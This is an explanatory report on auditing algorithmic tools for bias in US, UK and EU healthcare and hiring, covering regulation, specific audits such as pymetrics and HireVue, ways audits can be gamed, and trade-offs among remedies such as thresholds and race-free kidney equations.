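*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined 903 devices. The device summaries described a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those studies, 28.7% gave data by sex and 23.2% addressed age groups.

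A test may have been done even if its result is missing from the public summary, because the summaries are short and FDA reviewers also see confidential material. A summary that gives the racial mix of the test patients may still not report how well the device worked for each race. A hospital choosing between two devices usually has to rely on the public summaries, which in most cases don't show whether either device works equally well for all the hospital's patients.

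### Medical devices in Europe

More clinical software gets an outside check in the European Union. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs approval from a notified body, an organization that a government has designated to assess devices. Hiring tools will not need this approval.

The regulation requires manufacturers to show that a device is safe and performs as intended in the patients it is meant for, but it sets no bias test. A plan for a clinical study must address how well the participants represent those patients, and the manufacturer must keep collecting evidence after the device goes on sale. A notified body could object to a skin cancer program that was intended for everyone but tested only on pale skin. It would have to use its own judgment, because the regulation doesn't list which groups to compare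 or set a maximum gap in performance between them.

The AI Act's duty to examine data for bias will also cover AI in medical devices, but the Digital Omnibus postponed this part until August 2028. Outsiders will still see little, because manufacturers have to publish a summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of devices, which excludes most diagnostic software. American hospitals can at least look up the FDA's summary, though it is incomplete.

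### Voluntary guidance for US hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements, including governance, data security, staff training, monitoring after a tool goes into use, and risk and bias assessment. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors about known biases and whether they tested the tool on patients like the hospital's own, then keep checking its performance locally.

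This is closer to an audit than anything in the Section 1557 rule, but it is voluntary, and a hospital that ignores it does not lose its accreditation. The Joint Commission could change that by adding the guidance to its accreditation standards. Hospitals take those standards seriously because accreditation is one way to qualify for Medicare payments. For now, the guidance mainly helps hospitals that already want to check their tools. It could also help HHS judge what counts as a reasonable effort under Section 1557.

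### What hospitals do

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzes a national survey from 2023. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, most often to predict how inpatients' health would develop. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested the models for bias. Therefore, about 29% of all the hospitals (0.65 × 0.44) had tested their models for bias.

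Of the hospitals that used models, 79% got them from the company that supplied their patient record system. Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. Poorer independent hospitals were therefore more likely to use a vendor's model without testing it. These hospitals may also have the greatest need to test, because their patients may differ more from those on whom the vendor developed the model.

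A later ONC analysis, based on the 2024 survey, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and about three quarters of those hospitals said they had evaluated it for bias. That would be a big improvement on 44%, but the figures may not be comparable because hospitals often test only some of their models and analysts can count those hospitals in different ways. The gap in use between rich and poor hospitals remained, with hospitals in larger systems far more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones.

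Both surveys rely on what hospitals report about themselves. One hospital might count a full comparison of missed cases by race, sex and age as an evaluation for bias, while another might count a conversation with the vendor. The surveys don't record what the evaluations found or whether they led anyone to change a model.

The legal standard does little to close the gap between hospitals. HHS considers a hospital's size and resources when judging whether its effort was reasonable, so it expects less from a small hospital than from a large one. This is fair to small hospitals but gives their patients less protection. Requiring vendors to test on several kinds of hospital and publish the results would help more than asking each small hospital to run its own audit.

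### The UK liver-allocation score

A British case shows what can happen when nobody has to publish an audit before a score goes into use. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs in the UK, has used the Transplant Benefit Score to allocate many of the livers from deceased donors among adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. A statistical model calculates the score from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Each time a liver becomes available, the software scores and ranks every eligible patient.

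British equality law required the transplant service to consider how its policies would affect different groups, including age groups. It did not require an independent auditor to measure the score's effects by age and publish the results.

#### How the score can disadvantage younger patients

The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with the transplant than without it, but counts only the next five years. If $S_T(t)$ is the probability of being alive after $t$ years with a transplant and $S_W(t)$ the probability without one, then

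$$\text{benefit} = \int_0^5 S_T(t)\,dt - \int_0^5 S_W(t)\,dt$$

Two invented patients show the effect of the five-year limit. For simplicity, each has a constant death rate $h$, so the expected number of years lived out of the next $H$ is $(1 - e^{-hH})/h$. A transplant lowers the older patient's rate from 0.6 to 0.06 and the younger patient's from 0.4 to 0.02.

| | Older patient | Younger patient |
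|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next 5, without a transplant | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Years lived out of the next 5, with a transplant | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Benefit over 5 years | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Benefit over 20 years | 10.0 | 14.0 |

The older patient gets the liver under the five-year rule, although the younger one would gain four more years of life over two decades. Nearly everyone who receives a transplant is expected to live for most of the five years, so expected survival with a transplant varies little between patients, and the ranking depends mainly on how soon each person would die without one. Younger people tend to survive longer with the same illness, which lowers their scores.

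A calibration check would not have revealed this, because the disadvantage comes from the choice of outcome, as it did with the cost algorithm.

#### The evidence and the transplant service's answer

*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia and colleagues, 2024) calculated scores for modeled patients of different ages, much as an auditor would in a counterfactual test. Younger adults scored lower than older ones with comparable disease. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the disadvantage largely to the five-year limit. Doctors had told the Financial Times in 2023 that some young patients could hardly score high enough to get an offer, however ill they became.

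Modeled patients show how the formula treats age, but not how many real people it harmed, because some young patients get livers by other routes. For instance, people with sudden liver failure have a separate urgent list, and some donated livers are allocated without the score. To measure the harm, an auditor would need waiting times, liver offers and deaths for each age group, before and after 2018.

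NHS Blood and Transplant has defended the scheme, saying that it directs livers to the patients with the most to gain and that fewer people have died on the waiting list since it began. A committee of specialists monitors the results and can recommend changes. Saving more lives is a strong argument for the score, and many people would accept that a patient likely to die within months should come before one who can wait. But total deaths could fall while young patients waited longer and became sicker, so this argument doesn't answer the complaint about age. The five-year limit is also a choice about whose future years count. Before adopting the score, the service could have published its effects by age under a five-year and a longer limit, so that patients could argue about that choice.

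## Who performs the audit and what they may see

An auditor can test a formula like the UK liver score from outside, but needs the transplant service's records to measure the harm to patients. The organization under audit usually decides how much access to give.

### Levels of access

| What the auditor sees | Biases the auditor can detect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Low ratios, missing groups, totals that don't add up | Disparities lost in pooled results |
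| Answers to the auditor's own queries | Reactions to a name, an age or a career gap | How many real people a disparity affects |
| Logs of real scores, with groups and outcomes | Gaps in selection rates or errors, by job, site and date | Why the gaps exist |
| Model and training data | Stand-ins for race, biased labels, groups with few examples | What staff do with the output |
| The employer's or hospital's whole process | Biased search filters, and overrides that favor one group | People who never applied or never saw a doctor |

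Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the finished model. The same training data can produce models that behave very differently, so an auditor who sees only the data can suspect a bias but can't show that the model has it. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car. Querying doesn't expose the vendor's code, it works on any type of model, and an auditor can do it before the tool goes into use.

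Queries don't reveal what the developers intended or why they made their choices. Cen and Alur's example is Facebook, which around 2017 gave emotional reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. Someone who had seen that weighting could have questioned it years before the public knew. Similarly, an auditor who could only query the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied might not have learned that it predicted cost.

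Cen and Alur consider queries more trustworthy than tests of human recruiters, who can behave well while someone is watching. But a vendor could give the auditor a different version of the model from the one its customers use, a problem that Cen and Alur leave for future work. An auditor with both query access and score logs could check for this by rerunning some real applications and comparing the new scores with the logged ones.

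#### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor presumes one answer until the evidence rules it out. If the auditor presumes that a tool complies, a shortage of evidence favors the company, which then has a reason to hand over as little data as possible. Presuming that the tool doesn't comply gives the company a reason to hand over more data, since it then needs evidence to overturn the presumption.

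Suppose a tool advances 25 of 50 men and 25 of 50 women. The impact ratio is 1, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.48. An auditor who presumes compliance will pass the tool, but one who presumes noncompliance can't, because the true ratio could still be below 0.8. With 200 men and 200 women and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.82 and 1.22, and both auditors would pass the tool.

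The stricter presumption would be hard on employers with few applicants. It would suit vendors better because they can often run a new model on thousands of people's past results before selling it. New York's rules refer to a "statistically significant" audit but, as Cen and Alur point out, don't specify what the auditor should presume.

### The audit that pymetrics paid for

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, report on an audit of pymetrics by a team at Northeastern University. The university and the company signed a contract in March 2020 that set five questions:

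1. Does the code correctly apply the four-fifths rule to two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups?
2. Do the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Could faulty or deliberately biased training data get past the fairness check?
4. Do safeguards stop employees from releasing an unfair model, by mistake or on purpose?
5. Do assumptions made while preparing the data distort the check?

pymetrics gave its auditors source code, internal manuals and a day with the staff. It also gave them a blank copy of the template it used to build models, and completed versions from seven client projects. pymetrics chose five of the seven at random and included one because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias testing. The seventh project came with its full data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided and didn't tell the company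 which tests they planned.

pymetrics paid through a grant to the university, and it paid in full before seeing the findings. The auditors could publish unfavorable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although according to the paper they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

The auditors confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They tried and failed to get a biased model past the check by manipulating the data on a client's employees. Nothing in the software prevented a data scientist from releasing an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. Some groups had more missing game results than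 others, but the method of filling the gaps had little effect on the impact ratios.

By agreement, the auditors did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test intersectional groups. They also did not examine whether the games predicted job performance, or how pymetrics rechecked models already in use.

The last omission mattered most. Before release, pymetrics tested each model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each demographic group. The auditors could not directly check whether these players resembled the people who would apply for the job. They thought pymetrics' later checks on real applicants were a reasonable safeguard, but those checks were outside the audit. The code could therefore work as the auditors found and still allow the disparities that Bommasani and colleagues later found among real applicants.

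The auditors also had to trust some of the company's figures. pymetrics told them that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but race is missing for about 60% of the applicants in the later study. Both figures could be right, because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants for demographic information.

### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue sells software that scores recorded video interviews and games. It hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, to audit its ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) explains that the software scored candidates in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability. The employer then interviewed the highest-ranked candidates, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

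ORCAA mainly read documents and interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and organizations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It asked them how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. It concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA did not itself analyze HireVue's data or test its models. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's account of which improvements the company had made.

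This approach can still find problems that a table of impact ratios would miss. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, often because the answers were very short. Minority candidates gave such answers more often. HireVue began scoring short answers automatically, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. The audit report doesn't say whether the affected candidates then got better or worse scores.

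The dispute was over how HireVue described the audit. In its press release, HireVue (2021) called the audited assessment "a representative use case", but ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) reported that Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, accused HireVue of turning thoughtful work into marketing.

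HireVue replied that its press release had specified the narrow scope and that anyone could read the report. However, readers had to sign a legal agreement first, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use case, that this use case overlapped substantially with what most candidates took, and that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access.

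HireVue disclosed that the audit was narrow, but the word "representative" contradicts what its auditor wrote. The audit also left out custom assessments, which can predict a client's own performance reviews and so reproduce managers' biases. HireVue said it later hired another firm, DCI Consulting Group, for an audit that began in January 2023 and covered race, gender and combinations of the two across several job levels.

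Brookings suggests that the pymetrics audit was more thorough partly because academics have other income, while a consultancy depends on its clients. Two audits are too few to establish that, but auditing firms do face commercial pressure. O'Neil told The Markup that potential clients most often turn ORCAA down because their lawyers fear losing "plausible deniability" if the audit finds a problem they can't fix. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded another audit firm, had declined work when companies insisted on reviewing the audit before its release.

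### How a failing tool can pass

An auditor can make a failing tool pass without falsifying any data. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women for a job in one year, and the employer advances everyone who scores at least 70.

| What the auditor reports | Men who pass | Women who pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole year at the real cut-off | 400 of 1,000 | 305 of 1,000 | Ratio 0.76 |
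| July to December only | 200 of 500 | 165 of 500 | Ratio 0.83 |
| A cut-off of 60 | 700 of 1,000 | 590 of 1,000 | Ratio 0.84 |
| This job combined with another | 600 of 1,500 | 525 of 1,500 | Ratio 0.88 |
| The gap in percentage points, with a limit of 10 | 40% | 30.5% | Gap 9.5 |

Only the first row fails. The auditor could defend any of the others by saying, for example, that recent data are more relevant or that a larger sample is more reliable. New York's law doesn't say which period the data must cover, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to limit the data to the past 12 months. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes reporting only the groups that look good on one metric from switching to a different metric.

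Combining several metrics also leaves room for judgment. If a HireVue assessment passed 20% of men and 15.5% of women, the impact ratio would be 0.78. HireVue's rule, as ORCAA describes it, could treat a ratio slightly below 0.8 as inconclusive if two other measures were reassuring. Both would be in this case. The odds ratio, for example, would be 0.73, within HireVue's accepted range of 0.7 to 1.4. HireVue would then have advised the employer not to reject candidates based on that score. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the employer following the advice.

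#### Choosing the best run

A company can also run the same test several times and report the best result. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 50% for men and 37.5% for women, a ratio of 0.75. In a random sample of 200 men and 200 women, it has about a 29% chance of scoring 0.8 or more by luck. With ten separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.29)^{10} \approx 0.97$$

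*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) defines discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, as choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample. A developer can do this by accident. The researchers trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's selection rates, using ten random splits of each dataset into training and test data. With Boston mortgage data, logistic regression had an average gap of 20.08 percentage points, the largest of the four, but its best split had a gap of 6.74 points, which made it look like the fairest. With German credit data, its average gap was 9.22 points and its smallest was 0.80.

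The choice of place can have a similar effect. Black and colleagues trained and tested models on mortgage data from the county that includes Boston, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.69 to 30.63 points. These were small demonstrations with lending data, so the numbers don't carry over to hiring or medicine. But a vendor that tests a model at one hospital and sells it to others takes the same risk.

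### Proposed remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for the auditor to write down the period, groups, cut-off, metrics and number of runs before seeing any results. Black and colleagues recommend this, along with recording every analysis and reporting confidence intervals. Morla and colleagues fixed their analysis plan before collecting the latest data for AgentFairBench, after a reviewer criticized an earlier estimate. A fixed plan protects less when the company already has the data, because the company can look at the results first and then propose a plan under which it knows the tool will pass.

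A regulator could instead test tools on a hidden set of invented people, much as bank regulators run stress tests. Developers can't tune a model to data they haven't seen, although Black and colleagues warn that developers may learn to pass a hidden test over time unless the regulator keeps changing it. This would work well for software that reads résumés but would be harder for games like those made by pymetrics, because someone has to play them.

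Regulators could also choose the auditors. Vendors would pay into a common fund and the regulator would assign an auditor to each vendor, so an auditor would not lose business by reporting bad news. But the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well, which New York's department told the City Council it lacked. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, lets companies hire their own auditors but limits each auditor to ten consecutive years, according to Cen and Alur. An auditor could still become dependent on a client in that time.

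Companies object that giving auditors more access would expose trade secrets and personal data, and some laws support them. California's privacy law, for example, doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments. These concerns are good reasons not to publish code or applicants' records, but weaker reasons to refuse a confidential inspection. The Northeastern team signed a nondisclosure agreement and studied pymetrics' code and data, with names removed, on the company's own machine. Brookings proposes giving auditors unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and models, none of which would have to become public.

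Researchers who test a system without permission may break computer access laws, the auditor Inioluwa Deborah Raji told The Markup. A legal right to test would remove that risk, and a right to data would help more. The Digital Services Act gives researchers some access to data from large platforms, but hiring vendors and hospitals generally have no duty to share data with them. Bommasani and colleagues needed pymetrics' consent for their study, and their access to the data ended in December 2025. They want policymakers to create other routes for independent research.

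### Standards for auditors

Financial auditors have detailed professional standards, can be liable for negligence and answer to an oversight body. Brookings argues that algorithm auditors have no real equivalent of any of these. If a court later finds a tool discriminatory, the auditor who cleared it does not normally share the liability. Financial auditors' controls can also fail, as when Ernst & Young missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at the payments company Wirecard.

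The nonprofit ForHumanity offers a certification course for AI auditors, and its director dismissed the pymetrics and HireVue reports as "a consulting gig", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

The nearest thing to an international standard is ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025. It sets requirements for organizations that certify companies under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) notes that these include staff competence. The UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, has been developing a way to accredit these certifiers. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, such as its policies and responsibilities, so a certified company could still sell a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6.

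In September 2025, the UK government decided it was too early to accredit AI assurance firms, the law firm Wiggin (2025) reported. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* instead sets up a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and work out what information they should be able to see. Professional certification or registration could follow later. The government also considered certifying particular processes, including bias audits, according to ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector*. Certifying the audit process would be more useful to a rejected applicant than certifying the auditor's employer, because it could specify the data, metrics and access that an audit requires.

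## Correcting a disparity and checking again

When an audit finds a disparity, the vendor or deployer can respond in several ways, and each has a cost.

| Response | How it can reduce the disparity | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change the outcome label | The model predicts something closer to need or ability | The new label may have its own biases |
| Collect more data | The model learns from more examples of the group | Slow, and no help if the labels are wrong |
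| Remove inputs or reweight records | The model loses a stand-in for group membership, or gives scarce records more weight | Other inputs may carry the same information |
| Constrain training | The software penalizes gaps while the model learns | Some accuracy, and legal doubts in hiring |
| Choose among equally accurate models | The vendor picks the version with the smallest gap | The gap may be small only by luck |
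| Change the threshold | The tool flags or passes more people | More false alarms or weaker candidates |
| Withdraw the tool | Staff decide without it | Staff may be less accurate and no fairer |

The right way to correct a disparity depends on its cause. Retraining the cost algorithm on a different label helped because the original label was the problem, and adding more records with that label would not have fixed it.

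### Changing the data or the model

Removing race or sex from a model doesn't reliably make it fairer. Tipton and colleagues found 44 studies on correcting racial bias in healthcare algorithms and sorted the methods into eight kinds, including removing race and adding it.

Reweighting makes some training records count for more than others. If a group makes up 20% of a hospital's patients but only 5% of its training records, counting each of the group's records four times and everyone else's 0.84 times makes the training data match the patient population. But if the group has only 50 patients in the training data, reweighting doesn't add any more, and any unusual record among them now has four times the influence.

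A correction that works on one dataset may fail on another. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An found that reweighting their diabetes data narrowed the gap between groups in the share of patients flagged. On synthetic Medicare claims, the same approach widened the gap from 0.693 to 0.730.

A training constraint changes what the software tries to minimize:

$$\text{total penalty} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap between groups}$$

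Suppose one version of a model has an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.15, and another has an error of 0.21 and a gap of 0.05. If $\lambda$ is 0, the software selects the first. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the penalties are 0.275 and 0.235, so it selects the second. Someone has to choose $\lambda$, which means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

A gap can sometimes be narrowed with almost no loss of accuracy. For example, a vendor might train 50 versions of a hiring model that are about equally accurate but have impact ratios from 0.72 to 0.91. To avoid d-hacking, the vendor should choose a version using one set of applicants and measure its impact ratio on another.

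### Changing the threshold

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 100 in each group are sick. The hospital currently flags everyone who scores at least 50.

| Threshold | Sick patients found in group A | Sick patients found in group B | Gap | False alarms in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for everyone | 80 | 60 | 20 points | 140 |
| 35 for everyone | 92 | 85 | 7 points | 380 |
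| 50 for A, 40 for B | 80 | 80 | 0 | 200 |
| 65 for A, 50 for B | 60 | 60 | 0 | 90 |

Lowering the threshold to 35 for everyone finds 37 more sick patients and cuts the gap by about two thirds, but adds 240 false alarms, or about six for each extra patient found. That may be acceptable if a false alarm leads to a blood test, but not if it leads to surgery. Lowering a threshold can also widen the gap. If the threshold is so high that the model finds no sick patients, there is no gap, and lowering it can create one.

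Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, give an example of a gap at a shared threshold. They trained models to predict complications after surgery at US veterans' hospitals. The readmission model's sensitivity was 13.8 percentage points lower for women than for men, but its specificity was 11.4 points higher for women, and its AUC showed no clear difference. Women also had fewer readmissions. This suggests that the threshold caused much of the gap. A lower shared threshold would catch more of the women's readmissions, but it would also cause more false alarms among men, who had about 91% of the operations.

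Using a separate threshold for group B closes the gap with far fewer extra false alarms. But two patients with the same score would then get different treatment, which is hard to justify if the score means the same thing in both groups.

#### Levelling down

The last row of the table also has no gap, but only because the model now misses 20 more sick patients in group A, and nobody in group B benefits. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down". It can happen by accident, because software that equalizes sensitivity with the smallest loss of accuracy will usually raise it for one group and lower it for the other. An auditor can detect levelling down by comparing each group's results before and after the correction, instead of comparing only the gap.

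Making one group worse off is easier to defend when resources are limited, because the other group gains. If nurses can answer only 280 alerts, finding more sick patients in group B may mean finding fewer in group A.

Some changes help both groups. Tipton and colleagues describe a study of the Lung Allocation Score, which US hospitals adopted to rank patients waiting for a lung. Before hospitals adopted the score, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of white patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the list. Afterwards, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. The study compared two periods, so other improvements in care may explain part of the fall.

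#### Withdrawing the tool

Avishkar Sharma, director of AI at Jefferson Health, argues that a hospital should pull a biased tool immediately and then look for the source of the bias, as it would with a contaminated batch of anesthetic (Southwick (2026), *AI healthcare tools with bias need to be pulled*).

That is the right response if the group would be better off without the tool. But unlike a contaminated drug, which is dangerous to anyone who receives it, a biased model may still help the group it serves worst. Suppose that staff working without the model in the table would find 50 of the sick patients in group A and 45 in group B. Withdrawing the model would cut the gap from 20 points to 5, but only by levelling down, since staff would miss 45 more sick patients, 15 of them in group B. The hospital should therefore find out how staff perform without the tool before deciding whether to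 withdraw it.

### The ban on adjusting scores in US hiring

A US employer could not legally set different thresholds for men and women. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting employment test scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to race-norming, in which government employment offices ranked applicants only against others of the same race.

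The ban applies even when an adjustment would make the scores more accurate. If an audit found that a tool underrated women by exactly five points, the employer still couldn't add five points to each woman's score. It could instead lower the cut-off for everyone, drop the part of the tool that caused the error, or have the vendor build a better model.

Lawyers disagree about whether the vendor may use a training constraint. Those who think it is legal argue that the finished model scores everyone by the same formula, without race or sex as an input, so nobody adjusts anyone's results. The Supreme Court also said in *Ricci* that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to all races. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a federal appeals court let a county score a police exam using only some of its sections, chosen partly to reduce adverse impact, because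 the county scored every candidate the same way.

The argument against a constraint is that it may fall under the broad phrase "otherwise altering the results." It uses the race or sex of the people in the training data to change the formula, in order to change which groups pass. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion on disparate impact would make this riskier, since the department objects even to race-neutral changes made for that purpose.

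No court appears to have settled the question for machine learning. The constraint's defenders seem to have the better reading of the ban on score adjustment, because there are no results to alter before the model exists.

### Removing race from the kidney-function equation

Medicine has no equivalent ban, and for two decades US doctors openly adjusted a common kidney test by race. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle, to estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood. Researchers had found that Black Americans had more creatinine on average at the same kidney function. A 1999 equation therefore raised Black patients' estimates by 21.2%, and a 2009 equation raised them by 15.9%, according to *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023).

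The race adjustment in the 2009 equation for estimating kidney function could delay a transplant for Black patients. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time once their estimate falls to 20. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL, the 2009 equation gives about 21 if he is Black and 18 if he is not, so he qualifies only if he is not Black. A new equation in 2021 left out race and gives about 19 in both cases.

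Two US kidney organizations backed the new equation. Its supporters argue that race is a social category and a poor guide to any one person's biology, and that the old race factor kept Black patients from getting treatment. Williams, who offers the most detailed criticism, replies that the factor made the estimates more accurate. The table shows each equation's typical error relative to direct measurements, in ml per minute for a standard body size.

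| | 2009 equation, with race | 2021 equation, without race |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 3.7 too high | 3.6 too low |
| Other patients | 0.5 too high | 3.9 too high |

Removing race increased the difference between the groups' errors from 3.2 to 7.5, so an auditor who compared them would conclude that the disparity had worsened. The errors also changed direction. The old equation tended to delay care for Black patients, while the new one tends to bring it forward for them and delay it for everyone else. Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease and another 4.59 million would move to a less severe stage, while about 434,000 Black adults would gain a diagnosis and 584,000 would move to a more severe stage.

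Williams proposes a separate equation for each race. This would reduce the average errors but would still apply one adjustment to every Black patient, whether muscular or frail. If muscle explains most of the difference, as Williams argues, a better remedy is to measure cystatin C, another substance in the blood, which depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Equations that use both substances and omit race are more accurate, and their errors differ less between the groups. However, fewer laboratories routinely measure cystatin C than creatinine.

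#### Giving back waiting time

A new equation helps future patients but does not restore the waiting time that others have already lost. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates for transplant purposes in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required every kidney transplant program to identify the Black patients on its list who would have qualified sooner without the race factor, and to apply for the waiting time they had lost (UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*).

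HealthDay (2026) reported that by June 2025, 21,119 patients had got back a median of 1.7 years each. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slowly. The rate for other patients did not change significantly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds that 7,484 of the patients who got time back had received a kidney, although many would probably have received one anyway.

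An outside expert quoted by the Inquirer took the results to suggest that the policy had not harmed other races. That is encouraging, but total transplants were rising at the time. Moving one patient up the list moves others down, so some patients probably waited longer because of the policy.

The policy reached fewer than a third of Black candidates. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, told reporters that some candidates may not have been diagnosed until their kidneys failed, and that some transplant centers may have had fewer resources to search old medical records. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 Black patients at one hospital were eligible for a correction. Only 109 received one, 104 lacked the necessary lab results, and nine had died. Hospitals and employers that delete old scores and test results may therefore be unable to compensate people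 if an audit later finds a problem.

Some patients have sued. In February 2026, a federal judge in Georgia ruled that a Black veteran's discrimination suit against the organization that runs the transplant network could proceed, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*. That month, another judge was considering whether to allow a nationwide class action (Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026)).

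### When people follow a biased recommendation

Vendors and employers often say that a human makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how much protection that offers. They analyzed the choices of 528 people, recruited online, who screened invented applicants for 16 jobs. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were qualified white men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one was unqualified, so choosing three qualified candidates meant favoring one group.

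The simulated AI recommended candidates with different degrees of bias. These are the results for high-paid jobs:

| AI recommendations | Share of AI recommendations favoring white candidates | Chance that a participant favored white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
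| Moderately biased toward other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased toward other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

Real recruiters might follow the AI less often than the participants did. Participants had little time, and most had limited hiring experience. The candidates were also equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. But recruiters are also short of time, and many real applicants are hard to tell apart.

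Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, participants in both groups also chose the police more often for these men. The bias disappeared when the AI only flagged a risk of violence without recommending an action. Changing how a tool presents its output may therefore help when its scores can't be fixed quickly.

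People can also introduce a disparity that the model doesn't have. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, but recruiters turn down 10% of the recommended men and 30% of the recommended women. The tool's impact ratio is 1, but the whole process advances 45 men and 35 women, a ratio of 0.78. An audit of the model alone would miss this, so an auditor should measure the recommendations and the final decisions separately.

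### How a tool changes after an audit

A tool that passes an audit can become unfair later, even if nobody changes it. Researchers call this fairness drift. Davis and colleagues trained models on operations from 2013 and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, using data on about 1.74 million operations. They found that gaps by race and sex changed over time.

Updating the models did not reliably narrow the gaps. The researchers' software recalibrated the readmission model six times, the pneumonia model four times and the mortality model twice, each time because predictions had become less accurate for patients overall. When gaps were already changing, these updates closed some and widened others. Women had fewer than one in ten of the operations, so an update that suits the average patient may not suit them. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it covers one health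 system, so it doesn't establish how often drift happens elsewhere.

Whether an audit notices a change depends partly on the metric. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines what happens when a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same in the people who have it. For a group with prevalence $p$,

$$\text{share flagged} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

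Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two groups, and 10% of each group is sick. It flags 17% of each group. If prevalence in one group doubles to 20%, the model flags 24% of that group, and the ratio of the two groups' flag rates falls from 1 to 0.71. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so an auditor who compared only error rates would find no change.

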